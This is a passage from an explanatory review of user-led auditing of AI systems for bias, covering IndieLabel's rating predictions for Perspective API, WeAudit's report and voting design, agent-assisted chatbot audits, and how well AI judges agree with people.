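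A new user, Dana, rates the insult 3 and the slur 1. The first rating matches everyone else's, so Dana's offset is 0. The second is one point below the average for the slur, so Dana's p is 1, the same as Ana's. The predicted rating for the veiled hate is 2 + 0 + 0 + (1 × 1) = 3, although the annotators' average is 2. The real tool does the same with far more people and comments, and its numbers fit the ratings only approximately.

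### From predictions to an audit report

Once the tool has a predicted rating for every comment, it groups the comments into topics and names each topic after typical words, such as "idiot_dumb_stupid_dumber". Users can also create a topic by searching for a keyword. A chart shows where Perspective agrees with the user's predicted ratings. Perspective is *under-sensitive* if it treats a comment as harmless but the user would call it toxic, and *over-sensitive* in the opposite case. The user opens a topic, reads the comments, selects examples and writes an audit report explaining what is wrong. Auditing several topics takes about half an hour.

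The user has to read the comments because a predicted disagreement may not be real. Suppose Perspective disagrees with a user on 10% of comments, and the tool independently mispredicts which side of the threshold the user's rating falls on for 10% of comments. The chart would then show disagreement on 18% of comments, and half of these disagreements would be false. Reading those comments exposes the false disagreements, but to find real ones that the tool missed, the user also has to read some comments on which it shows agreement.

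False disagreements are more likely to appear near the top of the list because the code ranks disagreements by how far Perspective's score is from the threshold and ignores how far the user's predicted rating is from it. If the threshold is 2, a comment with a predicted rating of 2.1 and a Perspective score of 0.1 comes before one with a predicted rating of 4 and a Perspective score of 1.5. In the first case, if the predicted rating is 0.2 too high, the user and Perspective actually agree.

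Even a real disagreement is not necessarily evidence of social bias, so a claim of bias still needs a comparison between groups. For example, someone with a very low tolerance for rudeness will find Perspective under-sensitive on almost every topic.

### What 17 participants found

Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) published instructions with the *IndieLabel* code that list three kinds of audit for the 17 non-technical participants. Two used fixed topics, one with a model of the participant's own ratings and the other with a model based on a demographic group. The third was free-form. The study version required at least 40 ratings to train a model, twice as many as the public version requests. According to a note in the code, the team held back some ratings during the study, which probably explains the difference.

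Experts had already audited Perspective, so the team could compare the participants' findings with those of the experts. The earlier audits had found, for example, that it gave higher toxicity scores to text containing words for racial or gender identities, or phrases associated with African American English. The participants reported similar problems. They also found that Perspective missed veiled hate that perpetuates stigma and flagged slurs that marginalised communities have reclaimed, two errors that had received less attention. Some found that it flagged too many comments on sensitive subjects such as race and sexual assault.

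A system that relies heavily on individual words would make both of the under-reported errors. It would miss veiled hate, which often contains no offensive words, and flag reclaimed slurs. People who know how a community talks can recognise either one by reading it. These findings are fairly safe from prediction errors because the participants could read the comments they put in their reports. A claim about how often Perspective makes such errors depends much more on the predictions.

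The participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when the writer used it as an insult, while others thought it had no place in their community. IndieLabel keeps such differences visible by modelling each person separately. Lam wants developers to see these differences and then decide openly which view their system should follow. Developers also need to know how many people share a view, which is one reason to have other users check a report.

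### People unlike the earlier annotators

Collaborative filtering works best for people whose views resemble those of some earlier annotators. Suppose another user, Eli, rates both the insult and the slur 3. Ben gave the same ratings, so the tool predicts that Eli would also rate the veiled hate 1, as Ben did. Eli would actually rate it 3, but none of the three annotators rated all three comments 3. If Perspective also scores the veiled hate 1, the tool treats this as agreement and doesn't show the comment among Eli's disagreements.

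The people an audit most needs may often be in Eli's position. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They found that groups historically at risk of harassment, such as LGBTQ+ people, were more likely to call a random comment toxic, as were people who had experienced harassment themselves. The user's offset can capture this general strictness, but it raises the predictions for all comments equally. A gay user who is stricter than average about most comments may be more relaxed about a reclaimed slur. To predict that, the tool needs enough annotators with the same combination of views, and a few ratings from the user that show he has it.

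When the tool has little data on someone, its predictions stay close to the majority's view. For a completely unknown user, the formula sets bᵤ and pᵤ to zero, which leaves only the average opinion of each comment. A few ratings only partly correct this. The public version trains on 75% of the user's ratings, or 15 out of 20. With the library's default settings, someone who rates every comment one point more harshly than the crowd would get an offset of only about three-quarters of a point. Doubling the ratings would raise it to about nine-tenths.

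Lam's team showed that 20 ratings were enough to train a useful model, according to Stanford HAI. But an average result can hide large errors for a minority of users. A fairer test would withhold some of the existing annotators' ratings, predict them, and report the errors separately for each group and topic. Even that test would miss people whose views are absent from the data.

The public version doesn't reliably warn users when it predicts their ratings badly. Its code sets aside a quarter of each user's ratings, which could serve as a rough check, but discards the result. The quality message instead depends on the average difference between the user's predicted ratings and Perspective's scores. If the difference is under 1 point, the message labels the model "Good" and ready to use. At 1.2 points or more, it labels the model as needing improvement and suggests more ratings. The message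 can therefore warn a user who disagrees with Perspective about an accurate model, or label an inaccurate model "Good" because its predictions are close to Perspective's scores.

The group-based model is an alternative for people whose judgements are hard to predict individually. The user chooses characteristics such as gender, race, political affiliation and LGBTQ+ status, and the tool takes the median ratings of the annotators who share them. This can help if members of the group largely agree. But a median can hide disagreements like the one between participants over the disability slur, and a very specific combination of characteristics may match only a few annotators.

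### Adapting the method to chatbot answers

Lam thinks the same approach could work for a social media feed or a system that rates job applicants. The feed produces a ranking and the rating system produces a score, and a user can compare either with their own judgement. A chatbot's reference letter has no ranking or score, so the tool would have nothing to compare with the user's predicted rating.

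One solution would be to ask users instead to rate how stereotyped each answer is. The tool could then look for topics where it predicts high ratings. It could also compare its predictions for paired prompts, such as two requests for a letter about a supervisor that differ only in whether the supervisor is deaf or hearing. If it predicts that a user will find the letters about deaf supervisors more patronising, the user could read those letters first.

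New answers are a harder problem. Annotators have already rated Perspective's fixed set of comments, but a chatbot can write a different letter every time, and nobody has rated the new one. The formula then sets the letter's terms, bᵢ and qᵢ, to zero as well, so every new letter gets the same prediction for a given user. An organiser could save a fixed collection of answers and pay many people to rate them, but the collection would become outdated when the company replaced its model. A prediction method that also uses the text could handle new answers, though it might introduce its own biases.

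People may also judge an answer by what they needed it for. A blunt summary of a disability could suit a doctor and offend a patient. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which builds on Lam's work, presents a system for communities that collects people's ordinary conversations with language models. It treats each user's purpose and view of how the conversation turned out as central evidence about the model. This avoids guessing what people think, but it loses IndieLabel's main advantage because the evidence covers only conversations that people have had and described.

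### The public version

Lam's team later released IndieLabel to the public with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which collects reports of flaws in AI systems. Lam, Pan and colleagues call it a prototype in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*. Anyone could open it on Hugging Face, rate 20 posts and send a report to the alliance's AI Vulnerability Database (AVID).

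Each report lists the chosen comments with Perspective's score, the rating predicted for the user and a "user decision" of toxic or non-toxic. The code initially fills in that decision from the prediction. A report should make clear whether the user confirmed it, because a developer could otherwise mistake the prediction for the user's opinion.

In May 2026, AVID's page on Hugging Face listed the tool as "Sleeping", with its last update in April 2025. Hugging Face uses this status for apps it has paused, usually because nobody has opened them for a while. A visit normally restarts them, so the tool may still have worked.

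Jigsaw will end the Perspective service after 31 December 2026, citing lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and will not help customers move to a replacement (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). The closure also affects researchers. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from it for the measurement tools used to study language and evaluate language models.

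IndieLabel could still run after Perspective closes because it reads Perspective's scores from a stored file. Users could practise auditing with it or study how people's judgements differ. But they could no longer check a finding against the live service, and Jigsaw would have no working product to correct.

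## Comparing outputs, reporting harms and checking reports in a group

Each person uses IndieLabel alone, with a model of their own judgements. WeAudit, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University, lets user auditors learn from one another's findings, report harms and check each other's reports. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Claire and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, not on a chatbot. Most of WeAudit's features could also work for written answers, though some would take users much more effort.

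The researchers set six design goals after a preliminary study with 11 users and 7 practitioners (company employees who evaluate or repair AI systems). They then divided an audit into six activities. A user explores prompts, inspects the results, reflects on whether they are harmful and writes a report. Other people then discuss the report and verify it. The activities form two overlapping loops, one for investigating the model and one for deliberating about its outputs, so someone can go back and try another prompt after a discussion.

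In the main trial, 45 students, 30 of them women and 31 of them Asian, used WeAudit over several weeks and wrote 164 reports. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* that this trial evaluated the system as a whole. It shows how people used each feature, but not how much any one feature improved their audits.

### Two prompts side by side

WeAudit's main page shows the results of two prompts side by side. Someone who generates pictures of "a nurse" and sees only women may think little of it until they see pictures of "a surgeon" that show only men. A sidebar keeps a history of the user's work, which makes it easier to return to an earlier idea.

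Users may need help getting into the habit of comparing outputs. Deng and colleagues interviewed 12 industry practitioners for their earlier study, and one who worked on image search said that users do not always test what happens when they change a single word. This practitioner wanted to prompt users to do so.

The students spent 82.6% of their auditing time on the comparison page, and 74% of their reports compared prompts. They clearly found the page usable, but it was also the centre of the tool, so their time there is weak evidence of whether comparing prompts led them to more harms than a single search box would have. The other quarter of the reports didn't compare prompts, which shows that some harms can be identified without a comparison.

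A side-by-side display also does not account for chance differences between outputs. For a chatbot, showing ten answers to each prompt instead of one would mislead fewer people.

### Worked examples

Many people do not know what a useful audit finding looks like, so WeAudit provides 50 finished examples with explanations. Among 45 students, those who viewed more examples wrote more reports per prompt. The correlation was 0.77, which is very unlikely to be due to chance in a group of that size.

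The correlation still doesn't show that the examples caused the extra reports, because the students chose how many to read. A conscientious student would probably read more examples and also write up more findings, even if the examples taught them nothing.

Some students also submitted close copies of the examples. Copying would raise the number of reports per prompt, because a student who reuses a prompt known to produce a biased picture wastes no attempts on prompts that produce nothing to report. The examples would then cause more reports, but few of them would contain anything new to a developer. An experiment could settle much of this by giving the examples to a random half of users and counting only the findings that do not resemble them.

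Eight of the 12 practitioners in the earlier interviews wanted better ways to guide user auditors, and one suggested giving them a classification of harms to consult. But six feared that too much guidance, or the wrong kind, would make users think like the company's own team. One gave the example of asking users whether an output is biased against Asians or women, which tells them what to look for. If an organiser writes all the examples, users may miss the same harms the organiser did, even though they were brought in to find them.

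Examples written by earlier users from different backgrounds would reduce this risk. An organiser could also show them only after people have tried a few prompts of their own.

### The report form

ChatGPT and similar products let users give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. CMU's Block Center, in *Supporting Participatory AI Auditing of Generative AI Systems*, contrasts this with WeAudit, which gives people room to work out what is wrong. Its report form combines checkboxes, such as those for the groups affected, with open questions:

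- What did you see?
- Why is it harmful, and to whom?
- What would a repaired output look like?

Practitioners had asked for this kind of information. One who worked on a recommendation system told Deng and colleagues that a "stereotypical" flag was not enough, because the team needed to know the reason to think of a solution. Another found it hard to analyse representational harms without knowing why people with a particular identity felt offended.

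People who tick the same box when reporting a harm may be objecting to different things. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people judge 1,000 pictures together with the prompts that produced them, and analysed their 5,372 comments. For one set of pictures that showed only Black men, 26 people gave "stereotype" as the reason it was harmful. One commenter objected that all the murderers were Black, while another thought people of other races might take offence at being left out. The first complaint is about linking Black people with crime and the second is about a lack of variety, so a developer who saw only the 26 ticks could not tell which problem to fix.

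The comments also described harms that the categories did not cover. Fear was the emotion people mentioned most often, in 233 comments. Many of these were about violent pictures, but the second-largest group was about pictures that the commenters had not classed as harmful. Some of the fear came from distorted faces, a flaw in picture quality that a bias checklist would not cover.

When comments were optional, only 16.8% of the ratings included one, and a third of the participants never wrote any. A form that requires an explanation should get more of them, but it would also mean more work for the user and perhaps fewer reports.

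It matters who a report says was harmed, because people judge harm to themselves and harm to others differently. When Wang and colleagues asked about each separately, participants consistently rated harm to others higher. Someone who reports a demeaning picture of deaf people may be deaf, or may be imagining how a deaf person would feel. Both reports deserve attention, but the second is a guess that a deaf person could check.

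Users have to be specific when they describe how to fix an output. The teachers in Hawaiʻi who criticised a picture of a classroom full of Polynesian children could have asked for a more realistic mix of pupils, a more modern room, or both. Two people who agree that a picture is biased may discover, when they describe a fix, that they want opposite changes.

### The groups that reports covered

The students attached 205 tags to their reports to show which groups were affected. Of these, 76 (37.1%) were for race, 65 (31.7%) were for gender, and 64 were for all other kinds of group.

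WeAudit showed users which topics others had already examined, to encourage them to try neglected ones, but coverage was still uneven. Because no comparison group worked without this feature, we can't tell whether the concentration would have been greater without it.

Pictures may be part of the reason. People readily form an impression of race and gender from a face, but religion, sexual orientation and income are often not visible. Chatbot users might spread their attention differently, because text can include any of these directly. The students' own backgrounds probably mattered too, and public attention may have, as in the Twitter cropping case. An organiser who needs broad coverage could assign each participant a group to start with instead of relying on a display of neglected topics to interest them. But participants assigned an unfamiliar group would bring less lived experience to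 the task, and that experience was the main reason for asking users.

### Checking reports by vote

WeAudit surveys other people about reports so that practitioners can see whether anyone else agrees with them. In the trial, 84 paid crowdworkers checked the students' reports, and agreement averaged 80.35%.

The figure suggests that the reports were generally good, but it does not mean that 80.35% of them were correct. People may agree with a clear explanation of a harm out of politeness or because they have not thought of an objection. Mixing in a few deliberately weak reports would show how readily the crowdworkers agree regardless of a report's quality.

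An average can also hide the reports that matter most. For some reports, most of the crowdworkers did not understand the harm described. The students and crowdworkers differed in background, as 31 of the 45 students were Asian and 55 of the 84 crowdworkers were White. The trial cannot show that this difference caused the misunderstandings, but one would expect them between groups that differ in this way.

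Practitioners had described the same conflict to Deng and colleagues before WeAudit existed. One said that a company doing ordinary crowdsourcing would discard the answers of a person who always contradicts everyone else, but that in an audit this person may be "auditor number 39", the only one to notice a problem. Another practitioner thought that a few reports of harm might outweigh a hundred favourable ones.

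Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, estimated how often a majority would overrule a minority in this way. They used ratings from the same 637 people, recruited in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. For each picture, they drew five ratings at random from one group, such as Black participants, and five from everyone else. They averaged each set to decide whether the picture was safe, and repeated the whole process 100 times. They counted the pictures that, in at least half of the repetitions, the group judged unsafe and everyone else judged safe.

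Of 450 pictures that involved possible bias, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5% or 6%) that the other participants would have passed. White participants missed 17 that everyone else flagged. The rates would probably be lower for an ordinary collection of pictures, because the researchers favoured pictures on which earlier raters had disagreed.

Contest entrants had submitted all 450 pictures as unsafe, but raters trained in safety guidelines and two automatic classifiers all passed 307 of them as safe. Compared with the 637 participants, the raters and both classifiers missed many more cases of bias than of sexually explicit material.

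Changing the voting rule cannot solve the problem, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose five people check each of two reports. The first describes a real harm that only 20% of potential reviewers would recognise. The second is mistaken, but 10% of potential reviewers would accept it.

| Rule for keeping a report | Chance of keeping the real harm | Chance of keeping the mistaken report |
|---|---|---|
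| At least three of five accept it | 6% | 1% |
| At least one of five accepts it | 67% | 41% |

Majority voting removes nearly all mistaken reports, but it also removes nearly all reports of unfamiliar harms. Requiring only one vote keeps most of the reports of those harms but lets through many mistakes. Choosing reviewers from the affected group works better than either. If 80% of that group recognise the harm, a majority of five reviewers from the group will confirm it 94% of the time.

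Such reviewers are harder to find than the calculation suggests. People do not always recognise harms to their own group, as both the image-search experiment and the workshops in Hawaiʻi showed. Zhao and colleagues recommend treating an audit as the work of a community, which first decides who should take part. This brings in people who know the subject, but it requires an existing community whose members have some trust in each other, which a crowdsourcing website does not provide.

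*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling data, warns that standard measures of agreement improve when an organiser removes the people or labels that diverge from the rest. Dropping contested reports could likewise raise an audit tool's 80.35% figure, making the tool look more reliable while it finds less.

A tool could instead publish each reviewer group's votes separately. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), which studies models that predict people's safety judgements, suggests keeping the rules learned from the majority and adding those that only underrepresented groups apply. The added rules can only make content count as less safe. Like accepting a single vote, this protects minority views but can cause more false alarms with every rule added.

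Voting works much better for factual questions. Reviewers from any background can check whether a picture matches its description, and anyone can rerun a prompt to see whether the result recurs. A verification survey should cover these facts first, then whether the reviewer understands the claimed harm, and only then whether they agree with it, because a reviewer's failure to understand the claim is not a reason to reject it.

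### Deciding which reports matter

A company with hundreds of sound reports still has to decide which to examine first. Alexander and colleagues asked their 500 participants to make this kind of choice about AI agents, in 8,010 pairwise comparisons of cases. All the cases had already passed a statistical test, so the participants were ranking findings rather than verifying them.

They prioritised high-stakes cases, such as those about health, and cases with broad relevance, such as food choices. They also favoured cases in which every simulated member of a group made the same choice. The size of the difference between groups mattered less. Of the 306 cases, one about a job interview ranked first and one about bedtime reading ranked last.

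These priorities are sensible for the public as a whole, but favoring broad relevance puts harms that affect few people at a disadvantage. The participants also tended to accept disparities that matched their own stereotypes. A crowd that ranks reports may therefore give low ranks to the same ones that a majority vote would reject.

### Discussion

WeAudit has a forum where the person who noticed a harm can answer people who don't see it, which a vote doesn't allow. A student could improve a report by explaining to doubtful readers why a style of clothing in a picture is a caricature, or by learning from them that the clothing is common and the picture accurate.

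The trial gives only limited evidence that this happens. Participants wrote 62 comments, so at least 102 of the 164 reports had none. A forum helps only if people read it, so an organiser may need to ask particular people to respond to a disputed report.

Discussion can also reproduce the imbalance it is meant to correct. One practitioner warned Deng and colleagues that user-led audits might further marginalize some groups, presumably because confident people and large groups tend to dominate open discussions. Practitioners suggested that developers step in to amplify quieter voices. That could work with a skilled moderator, but it gives the company influence over a debate about its own product. An independent moderator would avoid this conflict of interest.

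A discussion may be useful even if people still disagree afterwards. A report that records that most reviewers saw no harm, that three people from the affected group did, and what each side argued gives a developer more information than a score of 40%. Somebody still has to decide whose judgement should count for more, and it is better to make that decision openly than to leave it to the voting rule.

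### What practitioners made of the reports

Deng and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners who work on generative AI about WeAudit and its reports. The practitioners said they could act on the reports and were interested in using them alongside their companies' existing evaluations. They probably valued the reports largely for the explanations, since practitioners had asked for these from the start. However, this is easy to say in an interview, and the study does not show that any company fixed a model because of a report.

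A good report form also leaves open some questions that practitioners raised in the earlier interviews. One of the 12 asked how a team was supposed to find the most valuable information in thousands of audit reports, and wanted software to help sort them. Another asked how many reports would be enough and what would count as success. At ten minutes each, one person could read WeAudit's 164 reports in about 27 hours, but 10,000 reports would take about 1,670 hours, most of a working year.

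### From pictures to written answers

Several parts of WeAudit would need little change to work for a chatbot. Worked examples can show a pair of reference letters as easily as a pair of pictures. The report form also works for text, and users can describe a fix more precisely because they can rewrite the offending sentence themselves. A forum and a verification survey do not depend on the kind of output.

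Comparing outputs is harder with text than with images, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that auditing text may need additional support. People can take in twenty pictures almost at a glance, but twenty 300-word reference letters would take about 25 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and by the end the reader may have forgotten how the first ones sounded. Asking the chatbot for a single word or sentence makes comparison easier but changes the task. An automatic detector like the one in *LLM BiasScope* can mark suspect sentences in a long answer, but it would miss the bias if letters about women were shorter or mentioned leadership less often.

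Conversations are also harder to report and check because a harm may emerge only after several messages. The report then has to include the whole exchange, and every verifier has to read it. Crowdworkers paid for a quick judgement may skim it, so checking a chatbot's output is likely to cost more per report than checking a picture.

Park and colleagues adapted WeAudit's workflow to a chatbot that recommends products to shoppers. Users still explore, inspect, reflect and report. The system suggests 12 approaches, including the paired-prompt method, in which users send requests that differ only in a stated characteristic of the shopper. It also points out possible failures, since users may miss a harmful claim that takes up one sentence of an otherwise reasonable reply.

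However, it has no equivalent of WeAudit's discussion and verification by other people. Software groups the finished reports, and practitioners decide which ones matter. This avoids the majority vote, but no other user can support a report that the practitioners fail to understand. During the audit, AI-written suggestions largely serve the same purpose as other people's examples in WeAudit.

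## AI agents that assist the user auditor

An *AI agent*, a program that uses a language model to carry out part of a task, can help a user auditor by suggesting tests, flagging failures in a chatbot's answers and drafting the audit report. It can also summarise many reports for a company. Park and colleagues built agents for all four jobs in Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC), their system for testing shopping chatbots.

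| Job | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting tests | Proposes three requests, with a reason for each | Send, edit or ignore them |
| Flagging failures | Reads the finished conversation and names the main failure, where it happened and how serious it is | Confirm or dismiss the finding |
| Drafting reports | Writes three or four sentences about what went wrong | Edit and submit the draft |
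| Summarising reports | Groups finished reports by strategy, failure and product | Decide which findings matter |

Users still read each reply and decide what to ask next without help. A poor suggestion from an agent wastes a minute of the user's time, but a wrong verdict on an answer is more serious because it can end up in the report.

### Three earlier tools

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes AdaTest++, which writes tests on request. Unlike BiasTestGPT, which generates sentences from lists of words, AdaTest++ lets users describe the tests they want in ordinary language and change direction after each result. Six practitioners at a technology company each spent half an hour testing either a question-answering bot or a program that classifies sentences as positive, negative or neutral. They found 0.83 failures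 a minute on average, across 26 topics. For example, the classifier rated "He was born into a poor family" as negative and the same sentence about a wealthy family as positive. AdaTest++'s language model wrote 80% of the tests that exposed failures in the classifier and 64% of those that exposed failures in the bot. Nobody did the same task without the tool, so the study cannot show how much it helped. Because the tool writes whatever the user requests, it also makes it easy to collect one-sided evidence. One participant asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons but never tried unbiased sentences about Mormons for comparison.

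Vipera helps people test image generators. It charts features of the pictures, such as the gender of the doctors in them, and suggests new prompts and new features to check. Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 20 students and four experts use three versions of Vipera for 15 minutes each. With AI suggestions, participants tried more prompts and checked more features. But they saved less evidence per prompt (0.8 charts or pictures with the full version, 1.2 with the simplest). Everyone used the simplest version first and the full version last, so they may have saved less because they were running out of new things to find.

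PersonaTeaming rewrites test questions in the voice of a persona, an imagined user whom the tester describes. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) tried it with 11 industry practitioners who were trying to make a chatbot produce harmful content. Participants valued the suggestions mainly for ideas they would not have had alone, even when they did not follow them. Those who edited the rewritten questions more had more successes (correlation 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Editing may have improved the questions, or people may have kept editing when they felt close to a success. One participant noticed that most of the rewritten questions sounded like an outsider describing a group, which is also a risk with imitated dialect.

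### Testing a shopping chatbot with and without agents

Most participants in these three studies already knew something about AI or auditing. Park and colleagues recruited 71 students from one university course, most of whom had never tried to find faults in an AI system in this way. The students tested a shopping assistant that the researchers had built on Google's Gemini 2.5, spending 12 minutes with the agents and 12 minutes without them. 35 students started without the agents and 36 with them, to balance out the effects of practice.

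The students could look for eight kinds of failure, including bias, unsafe recommendations, invented facts and breaches of privacy. The agents suggested strategies such as using paired prompts, building a false claim into the question, pressuring the chatbot or trying to draw it away from its role.

| Measure | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
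| Successful tests by all students | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Types of product per student | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Kinds of failure tested per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The success rate more than tripled with the agents, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The small rise in the kinds of failure tested could be due to chance. Half of the students (35) had no successful test in either condition, while 30 did better with the agents and six did better without them.

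The agents increased the variety of each student's tests more than the variety across the group. Even without agents, the 71 students together tried every strategy and tested for every kind of failure. With agents, more students tried each strategy, and the median rose from 10 to 21.5 students per strategy. Someone working alone would therefore gain more variety from the agents' suggestions than an organiser who already has a large and diverse group.

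The success rates combine all eight kinds of failure, so they do not show how much the agents help people find bias. The sessions were also too short for most bias testing. Students averaged 4.4 tests with the agents and 3.5 without, which may be enough to catch an insult or a dangerous recommendation but is far too few to compare two groups of shoppers.

### Better tests or changed judgements

Students judged their own tests, and in the assisted condition they did so after seeing the detector's result. A higher success rate could therefore mean that they wrote better tests, became more willing to call an answer a failure, or both. Park and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

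Requests that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in the assisted condition, compared with 4.4% without the agents. The agent's suggested requests succeeded 19.1% of the time, but the difference from 12.9% is small enough to be due to chance. Even if the suggested requests had worked no better than the students' own, the overall rate would have risen from 4.4% to 12.9%, which is about 70% of the observed increase. Students may have learned from the suggestions, and some said that they had. But the same increase would appear if the detector's verdicts had led them to count answers as biased that they would otherwise have accepted. Experts could test which explanation is right by judging all 558 replies without knowing which condition each came from, as Park and colleagues suggest for future work.

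The detector flagged failures in 275 of the 310 assisted turns, a turn being one request and its reply. The student entered the same category of failure as the detector on 264 of those 275 turns (96%) and the same level of severity on 222 (81%). Yet only 51 turns counted as successful tests, so at least 224 flagged turns did not, and Park and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

A possible explanation is how successes were counted. Another language model, GPT-5.2, extracted from each student's reflections and final report whether the student had concluded that the chatbot failed. Students entered the category and severity separately, so a student who asked about a dangerous product might have entered "safety" as the topic of the test while writing that the chatbot had handled the request well. This would also explain why students rated 133 assisted turns as high or critical in severity,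 more than twice the number of successes. If so, the 96% mostly shows that students accepted the detector's label for the topic, which is a milder form of reliance than accepting its verdict. Alternatively, GPT-5.2 may have missed many of the failures that students reported, in which case the true success rate was much higher.

The reports are clearer evidence of reliance. The drafting agent was available for 160 reports, and students submitted 150 of them without changing a word. One student said that with AI help "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". The agent wrote each draft from the detector's findings, so a mistake by the detector could end up in a report that looked like the student's own work. Such a mistake could also affect the count of successes, because GPT-5.2 took the student's conclusion partly from these reports.

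### Ideas and verdicts

Park and colleagues distinguish assistance that gives people material to reason with from assistance that does part of the reasoning for them. When an agent suggests a request, the user still has to send it, read the reply and decide whether anything is wrong, but the user can accept a suggested verdict without reading the reply carefully.

Of the students, 21 used none of the agent's suggested requests, 17 mixed them with their own, and 33 used only the agent's. By contrast, the students left 94% of the drafted reports unchanged.

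Suggested requests can still narrow an audit. Six students described feeling anchored by them, and one started writing prompts in a similar style after using a few. Students using WeAudit also copied its worked examples. The risk is greater with an agent because one model can supply suggestions to every user, so an organiser may get many variations on a few tests. Park and colleagues leave open whether repeated use would make people's audits more alike.

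Other studies confirm that people tend to accept verdicts from an AI. Many users of Vipera noticed mistakes in its automatic picture labels, but only about half of those users tried to correct them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect directly by having 410 people label texts on matters of judgement. Those who saw an AI's suggested labels often adopted them, which changed the overall distribution of labels. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. When these labels were then used to grade the AI, its measured performance rose. The same circularity could affect an audit tool that measures a detector's accuracy by how often users confirm its flags.

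Agreement with an AI judge can rise considerably when people see its label and reasons. In *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge and the majority of three people agreed on whether a chatbot's answer was biased in 79% of 125 cases. The three then reviewed the cases where they had disagreed with the judge, this time seeing its label and reasons, and decided whether the label was acceptable. Agreement rose to 97%. Some of the judge's reasons were probably good, but the new question was also easier to answer with a yes. Hida and colleagues warn against treating the 97% as independent agreement.

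The detector is worth keeping, because several students said it caught problems they would have missed, although others complained that it flagged harmless answers. A simple compromise is to have users record their own verdict before they see the detector's, and then let them change it. The report would keep the user's first and final verdicts, so a company could see where the first differed from the detector's and whether the user then changed it. Park and colleagues also cite a proposal by Tim Miller that an AI should present evidence for and against a conclusion instead of recommending one.

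### What practitioners asked for

Park and colleagues then showed the students' findings to four practitioners who evaluate AI systems at or with one e-commerce platform. Each practitioner tried the testing tool, read some of the audit records and explored a dashboard that grouped the records. The practitioners made specific requests, though four people from one setting cannot represent the industry.

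They wanted to know what the audit had covered as well as what it had found. One asked who had taken part and what the broad label "safety" included. Another wanted to see the success rate for each category on the first screen, without opening every row. The dashboard helps because it also keeps the tests that found no failure. A list of failures alone would not distinguish five failures in six attempts from five in six hundred, which call for different responses.

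The practitioners disagreed about what to examine first. One started with the most severe failures and another with the largest category. A third would report privacy and fairness failures even if they were rare. An agent that ranked the findings by frequency would have put some of the third practitioner's priorities at the bottom.

They also wanted repeatable tests, because after a company changes its chatbot, it needs to send the same requests again to see whether the problem is gone. The record must therefore contain the whole conversation. For a bias finding, it should also include both versions of the request and the number of times the user sent each, because one fair reply after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked.

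Finally, the practitioners wanted to evaluate the agents. "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents," one said, meaning agents that attack a system to find its faults. They asked when the suggested strategies had last been updated, why the agent had proposed a particular test and whether its ideas were becoming repetitive. Changes to the agents can also make audits harder to compare. If the number of failures falls between two audits, the chatbot may have improved, or someone may have replaced the detector with a more lenient one. Saving each agent's version with the results would help a company distinguish between these explanations.

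### How well AI judges recognise bias

Researchers often use language models to judge whether another model's answers are biased, but comparisons of these judgements with human ones give mixed results. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports one of the better results, in which GPT-5.4-mini agreed with two human annotators on 150 responses almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other. When the model labelled 200 responses twice, it gave the same stereotype label both times for 94% of them. In *AccessEval* (2025), three AI judges scored answers about disability, and each judge's scores had a correlation above 0.75 with people's ratings.

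How often an AI judge agrees with people can depend on what it has to decide. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) tested two AI judges on 100 stories. The judges matched the majority answer of four people in 82% to 86% of cases when deciding which character had the higher status, about 78% to 80% when judging stereotypes, and about 69% when identifying the main character.

Percentages like these can flatter a judge when most answers are unbiased, because a judge that never reported bias would often be right. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

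κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Hida and colleagues found 79% agreement but a kappa of only 0.31, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 70%. They prefer a different measure, which gives 0.70, because kappa can be misleadingly low when one label is much more common than the other. In one of their examples, a conversation about whether people should have children, the human majority found three of the chatbot's five answers biased, while the AI judge found only one.

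Some judges do much worse. In *CoBia* (2025), the average kappa between one AI judge and four human annotators was 0.10. Automatic detectors can also disagree with each other. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025) used an AI judge to check biases that another automatic system had flagged in translations. The judge confirmed 49% of them overall and only 14% of the racial ones. A user's findings would have depended heavily on which system the tool included, though these results don't establish which system was wrong.

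User auditors who work in less widely used languages have reason to expect weaker help from AI agents. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), AI judges usually matched people more than 85% of the time when deciding whether a model had agreed to write misinformation, but they were less reliable in Igbo, a Nigerian language. Judging bias is a different task, so the same gap may not appear there.

Matching the level of agreement between people is also a low standard when people disagree a lot. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), an AI judge's ratings of answers correlated with people's average ratings at only 0.42 for how helpful the answers were and 0.56 for how technical they were. Both correlations were still higher than the agreement between individual annotators, probably because averaging ratings removes some noise.

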